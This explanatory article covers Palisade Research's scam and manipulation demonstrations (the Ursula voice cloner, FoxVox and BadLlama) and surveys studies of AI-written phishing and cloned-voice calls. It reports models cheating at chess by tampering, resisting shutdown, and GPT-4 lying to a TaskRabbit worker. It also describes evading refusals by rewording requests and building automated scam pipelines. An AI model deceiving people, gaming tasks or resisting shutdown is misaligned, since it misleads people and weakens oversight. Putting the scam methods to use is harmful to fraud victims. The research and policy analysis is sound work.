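# Palisade Research's demonstrations of AI scams and manipulation, and Jeffrey Ladish's case for taking them seriously

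## Palisade Research and the demonstrations it built

Palisade Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how people could use AI systems for hacking, deception and manipulation, and how hard these systems may become to control. It presents its findings to policymakers and the public, often by demonstrating a working system. In July 2024 it announced two systems that concern ordinary people. Ursula takes a person's name, finds recordings of that person on the web and trains a model to speak in their voice. FoxVox, an extension for the Chrome browser, rewrites web pages to suit a chosen slant. Palisade had earlier built a program that hired people through an odd-jobs website.

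All three are demonstrations, meaning working systems built to show that something can be done. Palisade published no experiments measuring how often these tools work on people.

### Origins and purpose

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's executive director, came to this work from computer security. In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, an interview from before Ursula's announcement, the podcast host Daniel Filan says Ladish helped build the information security team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Ladish did so through his own consulting firm, Gordian, according to *Jeffrey Ladish*, a Foresight Institute biography. Palisade says he has also advised the White House, the Department of Defense and congressional offices on risks from AI and other new technologies.

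Ladish started Palisade in 2023, according to *Palisade Research*, an entry in 80,000 Hours' careers directory. The founding team had three members, one of them part-time. In an early recruitment post, *Palisade is hiring Research Engineers*, the team proposed to build demonstrations of dangerous capabilities in automated hacking, spear phishing and deception, and disinformation at scale. Palisade Research (2023) advertised the same programme that November.

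In October 2023 Palisade published its first results, from a project called BadLlama. It showed that anyone with the weights of Llama 2-Chat, a model that Meta had released for download, could undo its safety training for less than $200. (The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can train the model further.) Ladish told Filan that AI researchers already took this for granted but that it startled policymakers. The project had little to do with scams, but it gave Palisade its early audience in Washington.

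Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of $1.68 million and described Palisade's subject as the misuse of current systems and how hacking, deception and persuasion affect catastrophic risk. The emphasis had moved by autumn 2024, when Palisade Research said in a hiring notice that its immediate goal was to make policymakers aware of loss-of-control risks, meaning the danger that people can no longer direct or stop advanced AI systems. The notice listed Ursula and FoxVox under past work. Palisade was using tools about fraud and slanted news to introduce its audiences to a larger worry, which may help explain why it did not study either subject in depth.

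### Phishing, voice cloning and scaffolding

Phishing means tricking someone by message into giving up information, money or access. Ladish described its common forms to Filan. The attacker may link to a fake login page to collect the victim's password, or persuade the victim to open a file that installs malicious software. Some attacks take over a browser with a single click, but they are expensive and rare because they depend on flaws that the browser's maker has not yet fixed.

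The first message in a scam often only opens a conversation. Ladish once answered a Craigslist ad for a rental house. The supposed landlord, who claimed to be away fishing in Alaska, asked him to switch from email to text messages, which Gmail does not check for scam patterns. For a while the man did not ask for money or passwords, and Ladish could not work out what the scam was. The man then sent a link to a site that had an address closely resembling Airbnb's and was meant to collect Ladish's credit card details.

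Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person, so the attacker has to research the target before writing. Voice phishing is phishing by phone call or voice message. Voice cloning lets the caller sound like someone the target knows, using a speech model trained on or prompted with recordings of that person.

A language model on its own only produces text. It cannot search the web, place a phone call or keep notes from one day to the next. Engineers add these abilities with scaffolding, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. Anyone can ask a chatbot to play a phone scammer, and Ladish encouraged people to try such things. He told Filan that the same model can do much more once scaffolding connects it to a voice cloner and a phone line.

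### The TaskRabbit agent

A junior researcher whom Ladish was mentoring built a basic system that could hire workers on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for small jobs. One worker filled balloons and took them to an address. Another bought and delivered congratulations cards.

The system operated the website through Taxy AI, an open-source browser extension that uses GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to fill in forms and click buttons. The team did not have to write fixed instructions for every form on the site, because GPT-4 with a little scaffolding could handle web forms in general. Ladish suspected that the older GPT-3.5 would do much worse, though he told Filan that his team had not yet tested this. He also expected later models to need less of the TaskRabbit-specific software that kept GPT-4 on task.

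Ladish wanted to go further and see whether a model without safety training could break a harmful job into innocent-looking errands, leaving GPT-4 to deal with workers who would not know what they were contributing to. One idea was to have somebody deliver a flash drive without knowing that it carried malicious software. But he could report only two harmless errands to Filan. They showed that the system could get through the hiring process, but two successes are too few to establish a success rate, and neither worker had to be deceived or talked into anything doubtful. Ladish also granted that even a dangerous version would make little difference to marginal risk, the harm an AI system adds beyond what people could already do without it, because someone with enough money could hire a few engineers instead.

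### Ursula

In the same interview, Ladish said he would find it compelling to see an AI system deceive someone by voice in real time. He was not sure his team could do this soon, partly because of the delay before a model replies. Ursula handles an earlier step, obtaining the voice for such a call.

When a user enters a name, Ursula searches the web for audio or video of that person, extracts their voice from the recordings, and trains a voice model on the resulting clips. A scammer could already find an interview, cut out the other speakers and feed the rest to a cloning program, but doing this for many people took a lot of labour. Palisade Research built Ursula on a hunch that AI could do most of that work.

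In a trial, Palisade gave Ursula the names of 100 well-known media personalities. In about 30 minutes it had 80 of their voices, at a cost of about $1 each. One engineer had built the tool in less than two weeks, mostly from AI systems released in the previous two years. Palisade gave no measurements other than these figures for cost and speed.

Palisade obtained 80 voices, but it reported no test in which people tried to tell a clone from the real speaker, or in which a clone asked somebody for something. It did not explain what went wrong with the other 20 names. Answering questions on a call without an odd pause is also harder for a voice model than reading out a sentence, and Ladish had expected that to be the hard part.

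The choice of names also made the task easier. Media personalities have many hours of clear speech online under their own names. Most people have far less, and a search for a common name may well turn up somebody else. In its announcement of 5 July 2024, Palisade warned mainly about calls that seem to come from someone the listener knows and trusts, who claims, for example, to be in jail or stuck at an airport without money. A scammer would need a recording of a relative or friend to fake such a call, and Palisade did not show that Ursula could find one. The trial bears more directly on scams that imitate a public figure's voice, such as the fake Biden robocall to New Hampshire voters described at the start of the announcement.

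Palisade advised readers to notice when a caller wants money or private information, and then to contact the person the caller claims to be in another way, for example on WhatsApp if the request came by phone. If that is impossible, it suggested asking about shared history. This advice does not depend on recognizing a cloned voice.

### FoxVox

Palisade introduced FoxVox, a browser extension, six days after Ursula. Browser extensions are small programs that can read and change the pages a user opens. An extension like FoxVox sends a page's text to a language model with instructions for rewriting it, then replaces the original text with the result. On a newspaper's site, the change doesn't involve the newspaper's servers, and the address bar still shows the newspaper's address.

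In the Chrome store listing for *FoxVox*, Palisade Research discloses that the extension handles website content and asks users for an OpenAI key, the code that lets a program send requests to the company's models. Users without a key can share one that Palisade provides. Making such an extension doesn't take much skill. A designer at the consultancy IDEO proposed a similar one, which replaces a site's text with its supposed subliminal message, and called it fairly simple to make in IDEO's *pr;dr™️*.

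Palisade Research used the New York Times home page as its example. It had GPT-4 rewrite the page once for a viewer of Fox News, the conservative television channel, and once for a reader of Vox, a liberal news site. Both readers would seem to be looking at the same newspaper on the same day. Palisade gave the tool the tagline "one click to alter reality" in a list of its projects, and wanted people to experience how any website could push a hidden agenda or quietly flatter their biases.

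The store entry is more light-hearted, describing FoxVox as a small extension "to have fun with your friends" in the category Just for Fun. Version 3.1, dated 3 July 2024, was still current in 2026. The store listed 110 users in May of that year, and ExtScope's usage statistics page, *FoxVox*, listed about 96 at the end of June, with no reviews. If FoxVox has had any influence, it is not because many people browse with it every day.

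People who install FoxVox know that it rewrites what they read. Persuading people without their knowledge would need a different set-up. The owner of a website could serve altered text to chosen visitors, or an attacker could trick people into installing a disguised extension. Attackers already use disguised extensions, and Ladish gave Filan an everyday example of such malicious software, fake extensions that add advertisements to the pages a person visits. FoxVox therefore makes the technical part of the threat easy to believe. Palisade did not report whether readers notice the changes or change their opinions, or how often GPT-4 altered the facts of a story along with its slant. The last omission matters a good deal, since a reader can check a false fact against another newspaper more easily than a shift in tone.

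### Who saw the tools

Palisade has said little about who saw its demonstrations. In the 2024 hiring notice, it reported presenting Ursula to "several audiences of high-net-worth individuals and policy makers" but named none of them. In the early recruitment post, it described another demonstration, which used text, voice and image models together to produce a fake campaign to ruin a journalist's reputation. It wrote that policymakers had seen this demonstration, again without naming them.

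The politicians Palisade names were responding to other work. The technology critic Tristan Harris raised BadLlama with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at the first of Senator Chuck Schumer's forums on AI, and Senator Maggie Hassan cited it at a hearing on threats to national security. Representative Scott Perry later mentioned Palisade by name in a House hearing when discussing AI systems that pursue their own goals over those of their programmers. In *Help keep AI under human control*, a fundraising appeal from December 2025, Palisade says it briefed dozens of policymakers over the past year, including members of Congress and executive-branch officials. The material it describes showing them includes trend lines from the evaluation group METR, which track how long a task AI systems can complete, and samples of models' written reasoning from Apollo Research, which tests models for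 deception. The appeal does not mention a cloned voice or a phishing message.

Other groups' demonstrations to officials are better documented. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* reports that the nonprofit CivAI showed simulated phishing emails and deepfakes to California lawmakers, and that Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, who let the group clone his voice and image, called the presentation a wake-up call. In February 2025 a student group, MIT AI Alignment, demonstrated automated phone scams at a congressional exhibition where Representative Bill Foster gave opening remarks. These cases make it plausible that Palisade's own audiences took Ursula seriously, but they are not evidence of what any particular official saw or thought.

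Palisade documented its work more rigorously after 2024. Ursula's announcement gave only round totals. In *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, Dmitrii Volkov (2025) described how an outside service now records the team's every exchange with a model, so that anyone on the team can trace a percentage in a chart back to the runs behind it. He used the example of a study of models that cheat at chess by tampering with the game.

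Palisade Research's focus also changed with the chess study. In 2025 and early 2026 it published mainly on hacking and resistance to shutdown. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model broke into a simulated corporate network, and in another, an AI system controlling a robot resisted being switched off. Its more recent job advertisement, *Policy Generalist*, adds self-replication, the ability of an AI system to make and run copies of itself.

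## Ladish's argument about scams and persuasion, and the objections to it

When it announced Ursula, Palisade Research acknowledged that people have been scamming each other for millennia. But a convincing scam aimed at one person used to take more time than most scammers could spare. Many more of them can attempt one now that a voice costs $1.

Ladish had made much the same case about email in his April 2024 interview with Filan. He said ChatGPT could already look someone up on the web and write them a tailored message, though people recognized the chatbot's style unless the user was good at prompting. He still expected scammers to automate the research and writing, send tailored messages in great numbers and make a lot of money.

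Ladish was surer of this than of most forecasts about misuse because the criminals already exist. Very few people want to commit bioterrorism, so forecasting it means guessing how many would try if it became easier. Ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's files and sell back access, are an established industry. Ladish pointed out that they grew once cryptocurrency let them collect large cross-border payments that no bank could reverse. He expected them to use AI because it, too, would be profitable. But he told Filan that the criminals' motive does not show how well the new tools will work, or therefore how much fraud to expect.

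In *AI Threat Models, Hacking, Deception, and Manipulation*, a talk at a 2024 Foresight Institute workshop, Ladish applied the argument to fake endorsements, deepfake pornography and attempts to manipulate elections or markets. The motive is less dependable in politics, because someone trying to influence an election may never find out whether a fake recording changed any votes, whereas a scammer can see how much money each method makes and drop the ones that fail.

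### The cost argument in numbers

Some invented figures show how much the argument depends on cost. Suppose each attempt costs a scammer *c* dollars and each success brings in *L* dollars. If a share *p* of attempts succeed, the scammer takes in an average of *pL* dollars per attempt and breaks even when *p* = *c*/*L*. The table gives the break-even success rate for a scam that takes $1,000 from each victim.

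| Illustrative case | Cost per attempt | Kept per success | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person does all the work | $100 | $1,000 | 10% |
| Software does all the work | $2 | $1,000 | 0.2% |
| Software starts, and a person takes over with the 5% who reply, at $100 each | $7 | $1,000 | 0.7% |
| Software does all the work, and moving the stolen money costs $300 | $2 | $700 | about 0.3% |
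| Software does all the work, and filters stop nine attempts in ten | $2 | $1,000 | 2% of the attempts that get through |

The gap between 10% and 0.2% comes entirely from the two cost figures. Doubling the loss would halve both thresholds, but one would still be fifty times the other. Palisade's trial supports only part of the $2 figure, because the $1 it spent covered a voice and not finding a victim, holding a conversation or collecting the money. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examines another part of the cost by simulating the computing needed for a scam call in which a language model composes replies and an audio model speaks them in real time.

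The success rate matters as well, because a practised swindler may be far more convincing than a program. Say the swindler succeeds 15% of the time and the program 1%. The swindler then makes an average profit of $50 per attempt and the program $8. But one attempt by the swindler costs $100, which would pay for fifty by the program. Those fifty would make an average of $400 in total, so the program earns more for the same money, provided the scammer can find fifty suitable targets.

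Large corporate frauds don't fit this pattern. Ladish told Filan about the deepfake video call that persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to wire money to scammers. He put the loss at $50 million, and Palisade later gave $25 million. With that much at stake, criminals could always afford weeks of human labour, and saving $98 would make no difference. AI may have made that fraud possible by supplying the faces and voices, but its low cost was not why the fraud was profitable. Untailored spam doesn't fit either, because it was already cheap. At a tenth of a cent per email, a $1,000 scam breaks even with one victim in a million. The cost argument is therefore strongest for tailored scams against people with modest savings, who previously had too little money to justify hours of a scammer's time.

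### Conversation and trust

Human labour accounts for $5 of the $7 in the table's third row. A scammer who automates only the first message still has to pay somebody to handle the replies, and many scams, like the fake rental listing that Ladish answered, depend on a long exchange. Ladish told Filan that "the really interesting stuff" was whether a model could carry on a conversation that builds trust and makes the target willing to hand over information or do what the scammer asks.

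He thought models were good at one part of this, giving plausible reasons for odd requests. His example was a test by METR in which GPT-4 needed a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was an AI, it claimed to have a vision impairment. Many people found the lie frightening. Ladish noted that the testers had given the model a task, as a scammer would, and that it lied to complete the task.

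Poldrack (2026), in *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam*, describes such an exchange from the target's side. He received an email, under the name of the best-selling author David Epstein, praising his book. He only faintly suspected AI and replied sincerely in case the email was real. A response came overnight, and he kept writing even as he became fairly sure that no human was producing the messages, partly because he was enjoying himself. One case does not show how often such scams work, but Prada (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, reports an experiment in which participants trusted a chatbot more than human scammers.

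Filan observed that he could usually check the sender's address on an email claiming to be from Ladish, but that a caller could explain an unfamiliar number by saying he had borrowed a friend's phone. Ladish expected many people to lose money to such calls, and many more to learn that a call from a strange number in their mother's voice might not be from their mother. He called this "very unsettling" and thought it could be one of the big shocks of AI for ordinary people. By the end of 2025, the deepfake researcher Siwei Lyu argued that cloned voices had become indistinguishable from real ones (Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*). If so, honest callers will also have to prove who they are, including a daughter who really is stranded without her phone.

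### Two predictions from 2024

Most of Ladish's predictions, such as lots of phishing and victims, are too vague to check, but two of his statements to Filan were more specific.

Ladish said that language models, with the right prompting and scaffolding, were about as good as a decent human at writing one-shot phishing emails (single messages with no follow-up). He called this a hypothesis that his team was trying to test. Researchers can check it by sending model-written emails to one group and human-written emails to a comparable group, then comparing how many people in each click. The result will depend on who writes the human emails, since a professional criminal is harder to match than a paid student.

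In his other statement, he predicted when Palisade would be able to deceive someone by voice in real time. If it could not do so within a few months, he said, "I bet in a year we could totally do it", which means by about April 2025. He expected other people to do it too. One clear case would be enough to confirm this claim, because it is about what is possible. But one case would not show how often such calls fool people, and the cost argument depends on that rate.

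### From scams to systems with their own goals

Building a demonstration that needs a lot of scaffolding, or supporting software, makes more sense if the scaffolding will soon be unnecessary. Ladish told Filan that pushing current models as far as possible might therefore "help us look a little further into the future". He hoped to compare each generation of models with the one before, to show people how fast they were improving. But even if a better model needs less scaffolding, a scam still faces obstacles outside the model, such as banks holding suspicious payments and phone companies blocking numbers.

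Ladish worried more about systems that can deceive and also pursue goals and make plans. He said the models of 2024 could not take power. In Cognitive Revolution's *Reward Hacking by Reasoning Models & Loss of Control Scenarios*, a 2025 interview that first appeared on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he named deception, hacking and long-term planning as the most dangerous abilities an AI could have. He argued that training could encourage deception without anybody intending it. If developers reward a model for effective advertising, they will reward some misleading advertisements, even if they also try to reward honesty. As the model gets smarter, they will catch fewer of its lies. He compared people in that position to a rich six-year-old surrounded by adults who all offer to help with the money, where the child has little chance of working out which of them are lying.

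By 2026 Ladish was describing persuasion as a possible route to power. In Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, he said AI systems could control the world only if they ran their own mines, factories and data centres, or got humans to run these for them. They might pay people, as the TaskRabbit agent had already done on a tiny scale. They might also gain influence as politicians do, by being persuasive and building alliances. Ladish saw no reason why AI systems couldn't learn to do both.

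This goes far beyond what Palisade's scam tools support. A scam needs one person to make one mistake, often in a hurry. Keeping the support of a company or government would take months, and the people in it could compare what they had been told. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also discusses the possibility that an AI might convince people to act on its behalf, but argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not shown up outside them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar but more tentative view. Ladish's argument also treats lying and persuading as closely related skills, but a system could be good at one and poor at the other. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation,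 which deceives them.

### The marginal-risk test

Filan raised the common criticism that research on what bad actors can do with language models often skips the "Can I Google it?" comparison. Ladish accepted the test and said there is basically no difference between finding something on Google in five seconds and getting it from a model in two.

He praised a recent Stanford policy paper for making this point. He couldn't remember the title, but he very probably meant *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024). They asked how far models with downloadable weights increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including scams, and found that in most cases past studies had not clearly assessed this marginal risk. They described this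 as a gap in the evidence and asked for better studies, adding that the risk would change as models and defences changed.

For scams, though, a scammer with AI should be compared with one who has the same budget and older tools, not with one using Google. Scammers already know how to pretend to be someone's grandson, but they are short of time. Ladish described a similar comparison for hacking, in which human teams, autonomous AI systems and humans using AI all attempt the same security puzzles. Palisade could have run a simpler test for Ursula by timing a person with an ordinary voice-cloning program and the same 100 names. Without that figure, it is plausible that Ursula makes voice cloning much cheaper, but nobody knows how much cheaper.

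Ladish's main complaint about the Stanford paper was that it discussed misuse but left out what he considered "the most important part", whether releasing ever more capable models would help someone build systems that nobody can control. He answered Mark Zuckerberg in the same way. When Tristan Harris raised BadLlama, Palisade's project on removing safety training, at Senator Schumer's forum, Zuckerberg replied that people could already get the same material from the internet. Ladish told Filan that this was true, but that the government still had to decide how capable a system could become before different rules applied to its developers.

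This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the harmlessness of current models as proof that later ones will be harmless, but Kapoor and colleagues did not argue that. The reply also weakens the demonstrations as evidence, because if the case for action rests on future systems, a demonstration with current ones cannot establish it.

### Adaptation

People may also learn to cope. Palisade Research mentioned two defences in its Ursula announcement: Google's planned detection of scams during phone calls and an industry effort to agree standards for verifiable video. It expected both to take time to mature and longer to spread. Ladish thought email security would depend less on whether a message sounds right and more on proof of who sent it. Filan suggested that people might move from phone calls to services that check identity, and Ladish agreed this was likely. He said cloned voices were "not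 necessarily the end of the world" and that society was potentially pretty robust to many dangers confined to one field.

Ladish and the optimists differ mostly over how bad things get before the defences arrive. The wait could be harmful because cheaper scams stay profitable at much lower success rates. If an attempt costs $100 in human labour, a defence makes the scam unprofitable by pushing the success rate below 10%. If software makes the attempt for $2, the defence has to push the rate below 0.2%. Ringing the supposed caller back on a known number might do that, because it works equally well against a poor voice clone and a perfect one, but only if people remember to do it when they are frightened.

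In the 2025 Cognitive Revolution interview, Ladish estimated that if attackers and defenders had equal access to AI, attackers would have the advantage in computer hacking for about a year, after which the balance might begin to even out. One of his reasons was that attackers can tolerate unreliable tools. An attacker who crashes a target's computer can try another, but a defender whose repair crashes the company's computers has done real damage. Fraud is similar, since a scammer loses $2 on a failed call while a bank that blocks genuine payments loses customers. According to host Nathan Labenz's summary in the 2026 episode, Ladish thinks people will remain vulnerable to this kind of trickery even if defenders win the technical contest.

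### What demonstrations are for

Ladish builds demonstrations because he thinks officials lack facts that AI researchers take for granted. He had predicted that BadLlama would surprise policymakers, but he told Filan he was still surprised when it did. Some congressional staff already understood the point, and BadLlama let them show it to colleagues who did not. A demonstration such as a cloned voice also needs less explaining than a chart, and Ladish wanted a much wider public, including "people who are working on farms", to follow the subject so that they could have a say in decisions about advanced AI.

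The February 2025 exhibition for congressional staff had the same purpose. MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI* describes the MIT students' system, which gathered public information about businesses from sources such as Google and Yelp, then telephoned them and held a conversation using OpenAI's models and a commercial voice generator. The students planned to play recordings of calls to businesses that had volunteered and, where possible, to place a live call. They warned that similar systems could overwhelm congressional offices with calls from fake constituents, and they recommended watermarks for synthetic voices, ways to verify callers, and legal penalties for misuse.

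The system held live phone conversations ten months after Ladish's interview, so the delay he had worried about was no longer a serious barrier. But calling a business that has volunteered is a poor test of deception. The staff in the room also couldn't learn how many businesses would have hung up, because people who build a demonstration pick calls that went well. Palisade Research acknowledged this kind of limit in December 2025, writing that current research on how models behave "mostly produces existence proofs", which reveal less than Palisade would like about when and why models act as they do.

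Palisade's robot experiment shows a better way to use a demonstration. A language model controlling a robot dog interfered with the button meant to shut it down. Ladish told Cognitive Revolution that this was a demo of an earlier, peer-reviewed study in which his team had measured the same behaviour in software. The robot made the finding "more visceral", and people could check the study to see how often models resisted. Palisade had no such study to support Ursula or FoxVox.

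### Palisade's own aims

Palisade wants its audiences to reach particular conclusions. In its 2024 hiring notice, it said it was aiming "to slow potentially dangerous research". In its 2025 appeal, it offered to help policymakers draft proposals and said that it regularly advises Harris. These aims give Palisade a reason to publish alarming demonstrations and withhold disappointing ones. That is a reason to want records that outsiders can check, though it doesn't make Ursula's figures wrong, and Palisade did report that 20 of the 100 names failed.

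Volkov gave a partial answer in March 2025. He said that AI researchers often publish papers without code or data, or with a few selected transcripts, and that Palisade had borrowed stricter habits from the social sciences. The team stores its data with its code and doesn't put a number in the paper unless it is stored there. Someone accused Palisade in a widely read Twitter thread of making extraordinary claims, but withdrew the charge after the team showed them its data. This is Palisade's own account, and the dispute concerned the later chess experiment. Good records also protect against misreported results better than against a slanted choice of what to study.

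A more substantial challenge came from the AI researcher Neel Nanda, whose team examined Palisade's finding that models sometimes resist being shut down. Ladish told Cognitive Revolution that Nanda's team had considered whether the models wanted to survive or were confused by conflicting instructions, but he thought they had missed the most likely explanation, a strong drive to finish the task. He said his team ran the critics' clearest instructions on its full set of models and found that some still resisted. He agreed that the models probably weren't afraid of dying, and he accepted some blame for announcing the result on social media before the full write-up was ready. Because Palisade had published its transcripts, both sides could rerun the experiment, which nobody can do with the Ursula results from the round totals Palisade gave.

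## Whether AI phishing and cloned voices deceive people

Palisade never tested Ursula's voice clones on anyone. Other researchers have since sent AI-written phishing emails to thousands of people, played scam recordings to thousands more and, in a few cases, phoned people. Their results support Ladish's argument about cost more strongly than they support any claim that AI deceives people better than a skilled human.

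### Phishing emails

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test on 101 people recruited around universities. Participants were offered $5 and expected targeted marketing emails, but did not know that the researchers would record who clicked a link. Simon Lermen had worked with Palisade, although the paper lists him as independent.

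The team's software used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search the web for each person and compile a profile, then Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write an email from it. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. The same research and writing took about 34 minutes per target by hand, and the software did it for about four cents per target. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but agreed when the researchers asked for an "email". Such requests are hard for a model to screen because an invitation with a link is only phishing if the sender means harm.

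Of the people who received the fully automated emails, 54% clicked, the same share as for emails written by human experts. In a control group that received a reworked spam message about a research seminar, 12% clicked.

The evidence that AI matched human experts is weaker than it looks. With about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%. The experts also sent their whole group the same invitation to join a research project, while the software wrote a new email for each person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues) reported the same results in a journal in June 2026, when much better models were available.

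A far larger test produced lower rates. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) targeted about 7,700 employees of a German university during its regular phishing training. Given only an email address, their software read the first five search results for it and wrote a message using models that anyone can download and run. For comparison, a senior phishing researcher wrote tailored emails to 100 employees by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

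| Type of email | Clicked, Heiding and colleagues | Clicked, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | not tested | 3.7% |
| Written by human experts for their targets | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI, with human corrections | 56% | not tested |

The volunteers had signed up to receive emails, whereas the university had just warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. On the other hand, the university let the test emails past its spam filter, which a criminal could not count on. The software might also have done better with a leading commercial model. In both experiments, tailoring by AI increased clicks, multiplying them by 4.5 among the volunteers and by about 2.5 among the staff.

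In Czybik's study, the human expert was more than twice as convincing as the software, but far more expensive. If the expert's time costs $30 an hour, each click on the expert's emails costs about $14. The software's emails cost three cents each, or 30 cents per click. Ladish's argument depends only on that difference in cost.

Nearly half the employees had no public information linked to their addresses, so the software could not tailor emails to them. The people with the longest profiles were the least likely to click. The researchers found that when the model had more material, it used slightly less of it in the email. Prominent people may also be warier. Although Ursula worked well with heavily recorded media personalities, having more material about a target doesn't necessarily make a scam work better.

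Both experiments ended when people clicked a link. Neither required them to enter a password or send money, and many people who open a link would not do either.

### Recorded scam calls

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of AI voices, with a survey of 4,100 US adults and in-depth interviews with another 12 people. Each survey participant heard one recording or read one transcript, chosen at random. The callers claimed to be from MasterCard or Gmail, asked for a donation, told a story about the police and a grandmother, or posed as a sister in distress. The researchers made the recordings with six AI voice systems and used human speakers for comparison.

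Overall, 16.5% of participants complied, meaning they said they would do what the caller asked or were unsure. The rate reached 36% for the sister in distress, whose voice the researchers had cloned with ElevenLabs software. But it was 33% for a human asking for a donation, so the caller's story seems to matter at least as much as the technology. Participants' answers were better predicted by how persuasive they found the caller than by whether they thought the caller was human.

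The share of people who would pay during a real call could be higher or lower than these figures. Someone who is unsure in a survey might ask a question or hang up in real life, and many people don't answer unknown numbers. But fear and hurry could push someone to pay who calmly said no to a recording. The sister's voice was also probably less convincing because it wasn't that of the listener's own sister. The study is therefore more useful for comparing scams and voices than for forecasting fraud. Before voice cloning was cheap, Tu, Doupé and colleagues came closer to real conditions in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* by making scam calls to 3,000 people at a university without warning them.

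Heiding's team also estimated profits. A human caller on US wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the six AI systems would make between $1 and $3 an hour and the other three would lose money. Building the system would cost about $16,000, and a scammer using ElevenLabs to make one call at a time would have to call non-stop for 226 days to earn that back. With a hundred lines it would take little more than two days, so the development cost is not much of a barrier. The thin hourly margin is a bigger barrier, since it could disappear if fewer people paid than said they would or might.

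US wages are also a poor comparison for much phone fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists more than 80,000 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center about callers posing as tech support or government officials, with losses of over $2.9 billion. The bureau has worked with Indian police against call centres in India. Such operations evidently make money with human callers at the wages they pay, though AI may widen their margins.

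Lermen is one of the study's eight authors, again as an independent researcher. Heiding and colleagues list no affiliation with Palisade, and four of them work at Meta, which made one of the voice systems.

### Live calls

In *Sounds Vishy* (2025), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues had people talk by phone to a bot called ViKing, which, unlike a recording, could respond to doubts. Google's software transcribed the person's speech, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo composed a reply and ElevenLabs' software spoke it. Each of the 240 participants played an employee at a fictitious company who had access to sensitive information.

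The bot got that information from 52% of participants. The share was 77% among people who had received no warning about the risk and 33% among those who had received the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16. Participants had nothing to lose by being helpful, and Figueiredo and colleagues caution against applying the rates to real calls. The result is better evidence that software can hold the conversation, which 68% of participants found realistic, than of how often real calls would succeed. Unlike Ursula, ViKing could converse, but it used stock voices and did not imitate anyone the participant knew.

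*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested something much closer to the scam Palisade had warned about. The researchers cloned volunteers' voices and placed calls that seemed to come from a relative's or friend's number. The people who answered found the combination highly persuasive. The study had only 14 participants, in seven pairs, which is too few to give a useful success rate. The volunteers also supplied their voices, whereas Ursula had to find recordings on the web.

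The security company NCC Group has used cloned voices against real organizations that hired it to test their defences. Alobera, López and Lasa describe the method in *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing*. The team collected recordings of senior staff from sources such as corporate blogs and trained a voice model in a few hours. A human specialist then called employees from a faked number while software changed the specialist's voice in real time. The callers got employees to reveal confidential information, reset passwords and change email addresses.

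These employees were doing their actual jobs, which makes the tests more realistic than a survey or a role-play. But NCC sells such tests, and its researchers did not report how many calls failed. Ursula automates the collection of recordings, which NCC's team did partly by hand. A criminal who combined the two methods would still need a persuasive caller, or a bot like ViKing.

### Real cases

The $25 million video-call fraud in Hong Kong, which Palisade Research cited when it announced Ursula, shows that a fake executive can fool a company's employee. In 2025 an impostor sent Signal messages imitating the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state and the kind of target Ursula handled well. According to Axios' *Rubio impersonation campaign underscores broad risk of AI voice scams*, the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, apparently to gain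 access to information or accounts. Axios did not report that any of them was deceived.

Sharon Brightwell, an 82-year-old in Florida, had no such public role. She heard what she took to be her daughter crying after a car accident, and gave a courier more than $15,000 in cash. The Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) presents her case as an example of voice cloning. But it gives no technical evidence that the voice was cloned, and scammers have long run the same scam by having a stranger cry on the phone.

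Criminals who pose as a bank don't need to clone a voice, because customers don't know what the bank's employees sound like. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) describes Balonx, a criminal software kit that researchers at the security company Group-IB discovered. Its language model conducts the entire call as an invented bank representative named Carolina. A year earlier, Group-IB had still described real-time deepfake calls by criminals as limited, according to CCStartup's *Here's how deepfake vishing attacks work* (2025).

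In TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Mount Vishing Attacks With Real-Time Voice Cloning*, Alex Quilici, who runs the call-management company YouMail, said that deepfakes of chief executives were "certainly not widespread". He saw far more scammers simply texting employees under the boss's name.

### Fraud losses with and without AI

The FBI published separate figures for fraud involving AI for the first time in its 2025 data. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* gives 22,364 such complaints out of about a million (about 2%), and $893 million of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses (about 4%).

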